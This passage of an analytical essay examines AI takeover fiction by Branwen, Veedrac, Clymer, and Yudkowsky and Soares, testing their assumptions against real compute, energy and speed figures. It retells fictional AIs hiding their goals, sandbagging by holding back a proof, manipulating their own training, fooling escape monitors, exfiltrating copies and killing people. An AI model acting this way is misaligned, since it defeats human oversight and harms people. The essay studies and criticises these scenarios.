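where *B* is the batch size and *B*꜀ is the critical batch size. If *B* equals *B*꜀, the run needs twice the minimum number of updates. Adding more computers makes *B* larger, but *S* can never fall below *S*ₘᵢₙ.

In the story, Clippy's computers take several hours to exchange each round of updates. If each round takes four hours and training runs from Tuesday to Thursday, there is time for 18 rounds at most. Large models normally need tens of thousands of updates. Branwen says Clippy has invented far better training methods and "can take big steps". In the comments, he added that Clippy could make the training problem harder, which raises the critical batch size and allows fewer, more powerful steps. Both ideas would reduce the number of updates needed, but a reduction from tens of thousands to 18 is a lot to assume.

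Research since 2022 lends his view more support. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site takes hundreds of training steps alone before exchanging updates with the others. They reported 500 times less communication with no loss of quality. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on several continents. The model was trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of words), which took about 6 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a seventieth of the story's reporting limit.

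However, these sites were servers full of data-centre chips, and each had a complete copy of the model. A home computer couldn't hold a complete copy of Clippy2, and if Clippy split the model between several, they would have to communicate at every step, which DiLoCo was meant to avoid. Branwen's last argument was that Clippy only needs to train the big model once and could seize a supercomputer for it. That would be a better plan than the one in the story, where Clippy seizes a supercomputer but leaves most of the training to the scattered machines.

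Renting wouldn't be much easier. Clippy spends $50 million an hour on cloud computing. Renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost roughly $2.50 an hour in 2025, so this would pay for 20 million of them, far more than cloud companies have idle on a Sunday. *it looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* adds that a customer this large would have to produce documents and attend meetings in person. A commenter thought that an AI could hire people to do that, and the author had already conceded that Clippy might get past this obstacle.

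### Mathematics came first

The narrator looks back on Clippy with contempt after it has taken over much of the Internet. It was good for "basic security research and finding obvious bugs", but it couldn't solve any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carried a million-dollar prize. Clippy2 is far more capable.

In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, but no AI had taken over the Internet or the world. If events had followed the story's order, the takeover would have been well under way by then.

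Branwen's order was already a little odd by his own reasoning. He treats proving theorems and analysing source code as the same kind of game, in which more search improves the odds of winning. Clippy gets more than 10,000 times as much computing power to search with. If that makes it brilliant at code, you'd expect it to help a great deal with proofs too.

Mathematics is also in some ways easier for AI than a takeover would be. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can try many times and learn from its failures. A takeover involves opponents who react, machines that break and plans that an AI can't rehearse in full, and one visible failure might be enough to end the attempt.

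The proof is a problem for the story's critics too. *it looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* ends by arguing that people who are good at puzzles overrate intelligence. It claims that for most real problems, being a bit cleverer or thinking a bit longer achieves nothing, and progress means discarding the existing model and starting again. Its example is Mercury's orbit, where it took general relativity to explain a tiny error in the prediction. In mathematics, at least, machine intelligence has gone much further than this argument suggests.

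It is less clear what to conclude from the absence of a takeover. Current models may lack the ability, the motive or the opportunity, and these have very different implications. But the story's events were in the wrong order, so an unsolved famous problem is not a reliable sign that dangerous hacking is far away, or a solved one that the world is about to end.

### Who keeps the power on?

One reader in the LessWrong thread objected that this story, like others about a hard takeoff, skips over what the AI does once it controls the Internet. Making new kinds of machines requires factories, and building factories takes physical work. A quiet AI could spend a month ordering the equipment it needed, but Clippy attacks openly, which gives people a good chance to panic and switch everything off.

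Another commenter, PoignardAzur, argued that operators could shut down the main Internet exchanges and data centres within minutes, and that the power stations would soon stop if people started to die in large numbers. Clippy would then have to replace the mines, oil rigs, pipelines, lorries and power plants with whatever robots it had built in a few days, and those robots would need electricity too.

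Branwen replied that Clippy attacks in several ways at once, that governments have found it hard to cut off even part of the Internet, and that satellites make it harder still. Running some computers also takes much less electricity than running human civilisation, so Clippy would have plenty of time to sort out its power supply later.

PoignardAzur accepted that Clippy could probably kill everyone, given the story's earlier assumptions, but did not accept that what came next would be easy. Clippy would spend its first months racing to keep its whole supply chain working, and then years rebuilding a ruined economy. A severe solar storm at the wrong time could destroy it.

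PoignardAzur has the stronger argument here, because although "some computers" would need little power, Clippy's strength comes from a billion of them. At 300 watts each, they use 300 gigawatts, or nearly 9% of the world's average electricity generation of about 3,500 gigawatts. Most of that power reaches them through ordinary household grids, which need people to run them. If Clippy kills those people, it loses most of its computing power within days and has to survive on whatever small core it has managed to protect.

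Branwen gets around this problem with tiny machines that turn humans into "gray goo". He is fairly careful about these. He rejects the classic version, a single microscopic machine that can take anything apart, as physically impossible, and instead imagines an ecosystem of simpler machines, each with a neural network of about 10,000 parameters. But his promise to use only known effects covers only how Clippy learns. Somebody still has to design and manufacture the first machines, and no scaling law for neural networks shows how to do that.

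Later progress in AI has done least to answer this objection. A system can prove a theorem or find a software flaw from inside a data centre, but to do without human industry it would need robots that could mine, build and repair nearly everything. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working for a long time, so a story about it would unfold more slowly than Branwen's.

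### Which claims held up?

The early part of the plot has proved the most accurate. Branwen was right that fixed computing limits go out of date, that general models would find new software flaws and escape test environments, and that training can make reward a model's goal. He was wrong about which abilities would come first, and HQU's evolutionary design did not become the main approach. Training Clippy2 in a few days on home computers still looks close to impossible without the inventions he gives Clippy.

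Nobody has yet tested whether a reward-seeking model would try to seize permanent control of its reward, whether one lucky run could exceed forecasts by a factor of thousands, or whether an AI could manipulate most of the Internet's users at once. Nor has anyone tested whether an AI could survive without people, which is the weakest part of Branwen's case.

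## How do later takeover stories tell it differently?

Most objections to the Clippy story concern how its AI works, and several writers have reached the same ending with AIs that work differently. Some of these AIs are plainer or slower than HQU, and others have no goals at all. One of the stories came out shortly before Branwen's.

### Bigger and simpler

Edouard Harris, who co-founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, posted *AI takeoff story* on LessWrong in September 2021, about five months before the Clippy story. He sets it in "a universe a lot like ours" where the scaling hypothesis is completely right, so you can make an AI smarter just by making it bigger.

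Researchers in this universe discover, as a rule of thumb, that each neural network design has a maximum potential intelligence. How close a network gets to it depends on the size and diversity of its data and on the computing power used in training. A network might become smart by training on a quadrillion words of text, but not on a quadrillion games of tic-tac-toe. More parameters and simpler designs raise the maximum. The groups that accept this early get ahead by giving up on clever designs and putting their effort into simple models, huge datasets, hard problems and a great deal of computing.

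HQU is almost the opposite, an elaborate system of learners inside learners that stays small and gets lucky. Harris's premise has held up better, since the leading models are still large networks of a fairly standard type. But he goes too far in imagining a universe where clever model-building only slows progress and even cleaning the data hardly matters. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have recently mattered more than bigger training runs.

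Harris could easily reply that he only promised a universe a lot like ours. He claims only that if bigger is reliably better, dangerous AI could arrive without anybody having a new idea. His subtitle, "a continuation of progress by other means", adapts Clausewitz's line about war and politics to make the same point. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, was among those who gave him feedback.

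### A system that wants nothing

Harris kept the machine simple, and Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) also removed its motive. The main character is "you", the builder of a GPT, a model that predicts text. You have made it safe by giving it no wants and no memory. One pass through its network can manage about ten seconds' worth of human thought. It doesn't know what day it is, and it has no reason to care whether a question is about the real world or a fictional one. Veedrac then interrupts the story and asks readers who already expect a disaster to say exactly which of these safeguards will fail.

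A few days later you need a lot of paperclips by the next day. The model suggests buying them online. You ask for a better way, and it writes a short script for your computer. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas, then for code to carry out each one, and runs whatever code comes back. The model can write this script without a hidden plan, because it only has to recognise that a language model is a useful tool and that a helpful adviser might recommend one.

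You read the script and decide not to run it, which Veedrac calls the true ending. The rest of the story is about what might have happened if you had run it. Perhaps the script would have crashed. As printed, it misspells one of its own variable names, so each request for code would leave out the idea the code was meant to carry out. Perhaps it would have ordered far too many paperclips.

In the worst case, one call to the model identifies poor coordination among the programs and suggests fixes. Other calls rewrite the original program and spread to more computers, using a login command from your history. One branch starts saving its results in a database, which gives the system the memory that the model lacked, and then shuts down the less organised branches. The model is no smarter than before and still has no goals, but the programs around it now pursue paperclips without limit.

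Veedrac calls this story "an allegory about agents arising from non-agent systems". In the title's metaphor, the danger comes from being extremely good at finding answers, and agents, meaning things that act to achieve a goal, are just the easiest way for those answers to affect the world. In the story, if you forbid the model to call itself, it recommends calling another model. If you ask only for advice about a paperclip factory, it helps you invent self-replicating machines. The story therefore avoids the dispute about whether training makes a model want reward, which is a serious problem for the Clippy story.

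One commenter under *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* said it read "more like a story than an argument". The commenter thought Veedrac had separated planning from acting too neatly, because in practice you have to keep thinking while you carry out a plan. Veedrac replied that the system in the story does this, working out each step as it goes. Choosing the next step well is still different from being the thing that takes it. The commenter admitted not reading the post very carefully, but still had the same concern.

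Another reader pointed out that many highly optimised results are harmless, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood. Veedrac replied that the measurement is safe only because the task leaves so little room for choice, and that a baseball optimised hard enough for speed would end the world.

This is a good answer for open-ended tasks, but it doesn't support Veedrac's much broader claim that every model, whatever kind of system it starts as, will end up killing you through agents. The story shows that a system without wants could start something dangerous, and even this takes a long run of helpful suggestions from a model that can't remember its previous suggestion.

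The true ending now looks like the least realistic part. A commenter had already mentioned a project that let people operate their computers through GPT-3, and today developers routinely let models run code and call other models. No civilisation of paperclip programs has followed, so this loop is evidently not enough by itself. But Veedrac's model was supposed to have better intuition than any human who has ever lived, so running weaker models in the same loop is only a partial test.

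### When nobody can read the model's thoughts

Everything in Veedrac's story happens in plain text that you could read if you looked. By 2025, writers were more worried about models whose reasoning people can't read.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" in February 2025, the month in which the story begins. A company called OpenEye releases U2, a model that can use a computer, and then trains a successor, U3, to do research. U3 reasons in English at first, but its thoughts soon turn into numbers, which are far more efficient and which nobody at OpenEye can read. Understanding and controlling things helps with almost every task, so training gradually makes U3 want to do both for their own sake. U3 hides these goals, gets copies of itself out of OpenEye's control, helps start a war between the United States and China, and releases engineered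 organisms that kill most people. A few survivors live in enclosed preserves.

Clymer mainly argues that companies could bring about a takeover through steps that each make commercial sense. U3 doesn't need to read about Clippy or weigh a bet on an enormous reward. The preserves are unusual for this kind of story, but they make some sense. Feeding a few people would use almost none of a machine civilisation's resources, so even a slight interest in humans might be enough to save some.

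Readers may object that everything goes right for U3, and Clymer concedes most of this in his introduction. He says that the story is his worst nightmare, not a prediction, and that he doesn't expect AI to progress so fast or be so hard to control. He also finds it disturbingly plausible, but doesn't say how likely he means by that. By December 2026, nearly all of the two years in the title had passed without a takeover. That counts against the title's timetable, but not against Clymer's own view, since he had said he expected slower progress.

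Yudkowsky used the same idea about unreadable thoughts in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. One of the book's three parts is a story about Sable, an AI built by the company Galvanic. The video channel AI in Context later retold the story, and its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes next to passages from the book.

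Sable can remember what it learns, and it performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 GPUs (AI chips) for sixteen hours to work on a large set of mathematics problems. Sable thinks mostly in vectors, each a list of 16,384 numbers, and produces a hundred of them per second on each GPU:

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹² vectors.

Yudkowsky and Soares round this to a trillion vectors. They calculate that if each vector is worth one English word, a human would need fourteen thousand years to think them all, at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day. That total is spread across GPUs running in parallel. Each GPU gets through 5.76 million vectors, or thirty days of human thought at the same rate. Sable has therefore done the equivalent of between a month and fourteen thousand years of human thinking, depending on how well its machines can combine their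 work. The book compares them to 200,000 brains that share memories, which puts Sable nearer the top of that range. The comparison relies on an invented training method that is new even in the story.

Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis during the run but chooses not to, because a proof would attract too much attention. An AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026, fourteen months after the book. In the story, anyone who took the missing proof as a sign of Sable's limits would have badly underestimated it, because a model can do poorly on a test by holding back.

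Sable solves some easier problems instead. It knows Galvanic will train it on its answers the next day, so it keeps repeating the thoughts it wants its future copies to have. If the training rewards everything that led to a correct answer, it will strengthen those thoughts too. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the engineers are pleased with the results in the morning and go ahead with the training.

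Galvanic has half a dozen tricks for preventing an escape and has tested all of them on earlier models. They fail because Sable has thought so much about how to think that it now uses concepts the alarm doesn't detect. Copies of Sable later break into Galvanic and replace the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model the company is making. Sable also has an alignment problem of its own, because it needs an expert in biomedicine that it can trust. It deals with this by building a version of itself that is brilliant in that field and too damaged in other ways to disobey.

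A man-made plague follows in several waves. *The end is nigh*, The Spectator's review of the book, describes the plague as a "mega-cancer" whose first targets are AI researchers. The survivors need AI to treat the disease and robots to replace missing workers, so they help build the industry that Sable will need when they are gone. This explains who keeps the power on much better than Branwen's story does.

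### What is the Sable story for?

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, a page on the book's website, that the scenario in Part II "isn't a prediction". They think imagining the future concretely is valuable, and that stories can be compelling in ways that "dry reason cannot". But they warn readers not to get too attached to one version of events.

The website answers several complaints about the plot. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says Sable takes power so gradually because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. The book could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, then skipped almost directly to superintelligence. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, but not careful enough, partly because they think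 that's realistic. They give the same reason for having only one AI as smart as Sable.

AI in Context left the invented technology out of its 40-minute video. Its Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and changes its own weights directly. This was partly to keep things simple and partly to show that better versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. But reasoning in words also makes Sable easier to catch, since Galvanic's staff could in principle read that reasoning.

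Some reviewers objected to having the story at all. The Spectator's reviewer called the book's argument urgent but "not well developed", and complained that every chapter opens with a parable. The reading list for 80,000 Hours' video *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes several critiques of the book. One is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. Given the book's title, they expected it to be full of evidence, but found vague theory illustrated with long parables and analogies. They also struggled to identify which claims to answer, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't lay out their premises clearly.

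*Why did you pick this setup?* comes closest to a reply. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares say that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong, and that people could find implausible details in any story they told. They tried to show that Sable has many options and that the plot arbitrarily follows one of many routes to the same endpoint.

This answers a reader who rejects the book because, say, the cancer plague seems far-fetched, but it doesn't answer Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu. They complain that the book doesn't properly argue for the shared endpoint, and a story that follows one route can't show that all the others end in the same place. The other two parts of the book have to show that. The Sable story can help illustrate their argument, but a better plot couldn't make up for flaws in it.

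### Time, rivals, thoughts and second chances

The takeovers have become slower even as real AI has improved faster. In 2022, Veedrac's programs spread within moments and Clippy needed about a week. In 2025, Clymer's takeover took two years, and Yudkowsky and Soares followed one decisive night with a long period in which Sable still depends on people. *AI 2027* is also slow. Its AIs surpass humans at everything within a year, but in the ending where the race continues, they don't kill humanity until 2030. The later takeovers are probably slower because their writers give more thought to the factories and power stations an AI would need.

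Veedrac's story has a single user at a computer, and Yudkowsky and Soares's has one AI that matters and one company that fails to control it. Harris starts with several competing projects, while Clymer's story and *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's team, also include rival governments. Competition makes the humans' behaviour easier to believe, because it gives Clymer's fictional company, OpenEye, a reason to continue with a model it can't read. In *AI 2027*, a Chinese competitor steals a model from the American company OpenBrain, so every proposal to slow down raises the fear of losing.

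Clymer's story and the Sable story both tell readers what the AI is thinking, although no character can find out. This makes the developers look more foolish than they are, since nobody at Galvanic can see the thoughts that readers see. *AI 2027* also has AIs that think in numbers, but it treats this as a choice that people can reverse. In its happier ending, OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in English, so its staff can check what the models are planning.

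The takeover is easiest to stop in Veedrac's story, where you only have to leave a script alone, although Veedrac expects the next request to be just as dangerous. OpenEye could have stopped when U3's thoughts became unreadable. Galvanic's last good chance comes before the overnight run, when it has no particular reason to worry, which fits the book's view that people have to stop before anyone builds such a machine. *AI 2027* is the only one of these works in which people find evidence of misalignment in time and then formally decide what to do. Its two endings follow from the two possible decisions.

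Kokotajlo's team also has to keep its forecasts current because it published dates. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote that the team tentatively planned to revise its timelines every quarter, although it was mostly busy with its next big scenario. Clymer has much less to correct because he gave only a two-year period and said he expected progress to be slower. Yudkowsky and Soares say they weren't predicting the events in their story, so a real AI that behaved nothing like Sable would not prove them wrong.

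## What can a story convey that an argument cannot?

Later writers slowed their takeovers to months or years, but the two famous stories, by Yudkowsky and Branwen, depend much more on speed. You might expect fiction to convey speed better than an argument could, since few people can imagine a huge number when they read one. Yudkowsky and Branwen mean different things by speed, though, and a reader can easily finish both stories without noticing.

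### Two ways to be fast

In *That Alien Message*, three alien days last half a billion human years, or about 1.83 × 10¹¹ human days. The humans therefore live

1.83 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰

times as fast as the aliens. At that ratio, the ten years between grids take about 5 milliseconds of alien time, so the flickering stars amount to a video feed of nearly 200 frames per second. The million years before the aliens explain how to reply take about 9 minutes. The century that humanity spends on alien protein folding is over in a twentieth of a second.

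By the same calculation, the half-hour of persuasion, the five minutes on network protocols and the 9-minute wait take up only about 1% of the three days. Most of the rest of the half a billion years presumably goes on things that happen at alien speed, such as laboratories making proteins and the post delivering vials. People often object that a fast AI would still have to wait for the physical world. Yudkowsky's humans spend nearly all their time doing so, but he covers this in a few sentences.

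By contrast, the "billion seconds per second" in Gwern Branwen's story is the combined experience of all Clippy's copies. Humanity's eight billion people together gather eight times as much. Clippy's advantage is that its copies can pool what they learn, though only slowly.

Hard thinking mostly uses the result of one step to choose the next, and adding more minds doesn't let any one of them get through more steps. In Yudkowsky's story, one human gets sixty billion seconds of thought during a single alien second, or about 1,900 years to work on a problem. Sixty billion people with one second each would have the same total time, but each could read only three or four words of the problem.

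Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, puts a number on this:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*),

where *s* is the share of the job that has to happen in order and *N* is the number of workers. If *s* is 5%, even a billion workers can finish the job only 20 times sooner.

Branwen's narrator cites Amdahl's law to explain why LevAIthan, which has to stop for people, is so slow. The law also explains why Clippy wants the secret supercomputer. That machine can run only a few copies at once, but such hardware could be up to 10,000 times faster on some problems, and Clippy would be happy with a tenth of that.

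Parallel work does help when you can try many options separately and keep the best, as in the search Clippy uses for planning. Branwen's figure is 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, which multiplies the odds of winning by √10, or about 3.2. Even odds become 3.2 to 1, a 76% chance, so his "maybe" 75% is right.

The 200 points are also reasonable for board games. An old rule of thumb in computer chess gives 50 to 70 points for each doubling of speed, or 170 to 230 points for a tenfold increase. In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex and found that ten times the training added about 500 points, until the programs approached perfect play.

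The rule is less impressive when the starting odds are long. Suppose a plan has one chance in a million of working. With 10,000 times the computing power, the odds improve by a factor of 100, so the chance is still only one in 10,000. A chess program also knows the rules exactly, whereas Clippy has to plan using guesses about how people will behave. If those guesses are wrong, searching harder may just find plans that would fail in reality.

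### How fast are real models?

Developers measure a model's serial speed in tokens per second, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, offered to selected customers, that produces up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Two months earlier, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) had reached 1,000 tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model.

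AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at ten words a second. OpenAI's 750 tokens a second are about 560 words, so by that estimate its model runs at about 56 times human speed.

Critch uses a much larger ratio in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, saying that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells. A commenter traced this figure to dividing a chip's billion cycles per second by a neuron's hundred. Others thought no AI would run that much faster than a brain, partly because of the heat, but found 100 times faster quite plausible.

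| | Speed compared with a human | Thinking done in three days |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in *That Alien Message* | 60 billion | 500 million years |
| Critch's ratio of transistors to neurons | 10 million | 82,000 years |
| Yudkowsky's example on Bankless | 10,000 | 82 years |
| Xiaomi's fast mode | 75 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's Ultrafast mode | 56 | 5½ months |
| AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2027 | 50 | 5 months |
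| GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed | 4 | 12 days |
| One copy of Clippy in a simulation | about 1 | 3 days |

The conversion is rough. If people think at 200 words a minute, the rate used for Sable, OpenAI's model is about 170 times as fast as a person. A model may need many more words than a person to reach the same conclusion. But these uncertainties hardly matter, because Yudkowsky's ratio is about a billion times larger than that of any model on sale.

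AI 2027 forecast that a leading company would run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. A model that isn't superintelligent reached that speed sixteen months early.

The number of AI agents that could run at once has come much closer to the numbers in fiction. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. This projection is based on memory chip shipments, and slow data centre construction could delay it. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

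Counts like these depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares its own estimate with a simpler one that divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain. The simpler method gives about 100,000 workers, roughly 500 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate.

Clippy's billion copies are therefore only 6 to 30 times the number of frontier agents that chips shipped by the end of 2027 might support, and models that need less compute could reach a billion. Branwen's number seemed extreme in 2022 but now looks fairly ordinary, while Yudkowsky's ratio is still far beyond any known hardware. Yudkowsky gives his aliens different physics and better computers, so the ratio is consistent within the story but isn't a forecast for our world.

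### One point, told twice

Yudkowsky makes his point about evidence once as a story and once as an essay, which allows a rough comparison.

In the essay, Yudkowsky mostly asserts that physics can be inferred from pictures, but in the story he shows how the inference might go. People test the theories they built on earlier grids against each new one, and fresh students check them again. A reader could come away with some idea of how to make such inferences without fooling themselves. But nobody could work out from the story that one bit eliminates at most half the probability on average, or what Solomonoff induction is.

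Readers also checked the two versions differently. titotal's long critique was about the essay's falling apple. The story makes a similar claim, that a third grid reveals the acceleration of alien objects, but it got far less attention. One reason is that Yudkowsky gives the story's humans ten years and most of the planet's brainpower for each grid, which makes their success more believable. Readers may also treat a definite sentence about a webcam as a claim to test, but accept the same idea in a plot as something that just happens.

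The comparison covers only the evidence, because the essay ends before the escape. Yudkowsky never explicitly lays out the premises for why a fast mind would get out of its box, so someone who read only the essay would miss the argument about AI.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about thought experiments. In "Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?" (1996), John Norton argued that a thought experiment is an argument with picturesque details, and that if it gives you knowledge, you can rewrite it as premises and a conclusion without losing anything that matters. Tamar Gendler disagreed in 1998, using Galileo's attack on the idea that heavy things fall faster. If they did, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone because it weighs more. Gendler thought that a stubborn opponent could escape the written-out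 argument by adding a strange premise about tied objects, but that imagining the stones makes such escapes look silly.

"That Alien Message" can do something similar by getting a doubtful reader to plan the escape. But Galileo's readers had watched things fall all their lives, so they had good reason to trust what they imagined. Nobody has been an AI or thought 60 billion times faster than their jailers, so a reader's confidence about what would happen next is weaker evidence.

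Philosophers disagree about whether fiction teaches anything at all. Jerome Stolnitz argued in "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art" (1992) that the truths people take from novels are banal once stated, and that nothing in the novel confirms them. In "The Wheel of Virtue" (2002), Noël Carroll replied that the same objections would rule out many of philosophers' own examples, which are also invented. He thought that fiction and these examples could both work by getting people to use knowledge they already have. Gregory Currie is more doubtful than Carroll in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). He treats fiction mainly as an exercise of the imagination, and notes that people who believe it teaches a great deal have offered little evidence.

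Carroll's defence suits these stories better than the idea that they report discoveries. Researchers had already published the finding that networks can suddenly learn a rule, so Branwen didn't discover it by writing the Clippy story. At most, he could get readers to connect things they already knew separately. A reader who learns something new by following a link learns it from the paper, though they might never have opened the paper without the story.

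### Why make a dull evening strange?

This is roughly the purpose of defamiliarization, which Branwen mentions under his title. Viktor Shklovsky's essay on it, "Art as Device", quotes an entry from Tolstoy's diary. Tolstoy was dusting a room and could not remember whether he had already done the sofa, because he had done such things so often that he no longer noticed them. He reflected that a life spent this way might as well not have happened. Shklovsky thought art could prevent this inattention, if necessary by making things slower and harder to take in.

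The Clippy story draws attention to the unattended training run, which most people in the field would consider part of an ordinary evening and not think about further. Yudkowsky does something similar with video. A webcam's next frame arrives before you can notice the gap, but the humans in his story have ten years between frames, long enough to build careers.

Some research supports the claim about attention. In experiments published in 1994, David Miall and Don Kuiken had people read short stories one segment at a time on a computer. The readers spent longer on segments with more unusual language and rated them as more striking and more moving. These results don't show that the readers understood those segments more accurately.

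Shklovsky's theory also implies that the effect wears off, because people get used to artistic devices too. Reading about a program that browsed live websites while its owner slept was unsettling in 2022, but in 2026 people pay for products that do this. A new reader may find HQU's access to websites less strange than Branwen intended, and might need a different story to notice the habit again.

### Four things a story might do

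People could defend takeover fiction on at least four grounds. A story might help readers feel what a number means, let them see from another mind's perspective, force its author to work out every step between cause and outcome, or describe one path to disaster for someone who can't picture any.

Yudkowsky replaces a ratio of 60 billion with ten years, which readers can imagine, and fills those years with rival theories and new students. This helps, though readers still don't really feel the ratio itself, and a single sentence about three days and half a billion years achieves most of the same effect. The technique can also mislead, as in Branwen's story, where "a billion seconds per second" sounds like the kind of speed Yudkowsky describes and can make a reader feel the wrong number.

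*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) lists some reasons why warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public action. One is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows if it keeps doubling. Another is that people find nothing in the warnings that relates to their own lives. Branwen's headings, which run from a second to a century, may help counter the bias, but they do little to connect the danger to the lives of readers who aren't machine learning researchers.

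Two studies on other topics show how much a personal connection can matter. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had people spend about six minutes writing a story about their own lives with an AI's help. In one study, the story was about the participant facing a 14-month wait for a medical appointment because of cuts to training grants. In the other, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting the participant's day. Other participants either read an expert's story on the same topic or wrote about something unrelated. The two studies had 1,007 and 894 participants.

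| Effect of writing about your own life, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close it felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy views, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy views, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

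The personal story made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy views much more for satellites. Making people feel a risk is therefore different from persuading them to do something about it. In the first study, the comparison with a ready-made story is a little unfair, because the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured rather than about a delayed appointment. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that absorption in the story added little once they had accounted for how close the risk felt. A takeover story that happens to somebody else may absorb its readers without making the risk feel close, which is the more useful effect.

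A story can put readers in another mind's place more easily than an argument can. A diagram can show that an AI thinks quickly, but it can't easily get you to plan an escape, as Yudkowsky's role reversal does. But readers may end up imagining themselves instead. A commenter under *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* complained that talking about speed suggests an AI that is human but faster, and wanted examples in which it also understands the world differently. Yudkowsky's story doesn't offer this, because it deliberately puts humans in the AI's role. HQU is a better example, because following its reasoning means taking seriously a 0.001% chance of being Clippy, which few people would do about themselves.

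Simply describing an AI in human terms doesn't seem to change how people see AI very much. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had people in the United States read articles about AI that were edited either to use words like "think" or to avoid them. The wording made little or no difference to their views on subjects such as losing control of AI. The articles were ordinary explanatory text, so the study doesn't show how people are affected by spending half an hour following an AI's plans in a story. But if a story does change how people see AI, verbs like "decides" are probably not the main reason.

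The claim that fiction forces authors to fill the gaps is the least convincing of the four. An author who doesn't know how something would happen can still write that it happened. Yudkowsky gets his humans out of the box by having them persuade the aliens "oh-so-carefully", and Branwen leaves the physical work of the takeover to tiny machines. But a plot can make a gap easier for readers to see. "A superintelligence would then gain control" gives them little to dispute, whereas Clippy's billion computers led readers to ask who was running the power stations. That benefit depended on critics who knew the subject, and most stories don't attract so many of them.

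A story can show a path to AI takeover to someone who can't picture one, but it doesn't give them a reason to think that path is likely. Branwen's path is better supported than Yudkowsky's because he links many of its pieces to real papers, but the confusion over HQU's design shows that having the pieces isn't enough to support the whole path.

Even as persuasion, a single story may have little effect. Critch had spent about twelve years explaining AI risk to people, who often asked for one story of how things could go wrong. After hearing a plausible one, they would think of a way to prevent it and go back to seeing no risk. They concluded that there might be many routes to disaster only after hearing several stories.

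### Do stories change people's minds?

Across many topics, stories persuade people a little. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard combined experiments that compared people who had read or watched a story with people who hadn't. The correlation between getting the story and holding views in line with it was 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes. You can convert a correlation *r* between two equal groups into standard deviations with

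*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²),

which gives about 0.35 and 0.39. With a difference of 0.39, someone picked at random from the story group would agree with the story more than someone picked from the other group about 61% of the time.

Much of that could be the effect of getting any message. In 2015, Fuyuan Shen, Vivian Sheer and Ruobing Li looked at health communication, where stories were usually compared with messages that had no story. They found a correlation of only 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations, which reduces the 61% to 54%. Stories in audio or video had an effect, but printed ones had no significant effect. That is discouraging for two works that most people read on a web page, although a health leaflet with a short anecdote isn't much like the Clippy story.

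Traci Freling and colleagues concluded in a 2020 meta-analysis that statistics usually persuade people more than anecdotes do. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally involved, for instance because the threat was severe or the issue concerned their own health. An AI takeover would be a severe threat, but this result applies only if the reader believes in it enough to be worried.

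Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that readers who were more absorbed in a story about a murder in a shopping mall agreed more with what it implied and noticed fewer parts that seemed false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made no difference. A vivid story can therefore persuade readers of a false claim as easily as a true one.

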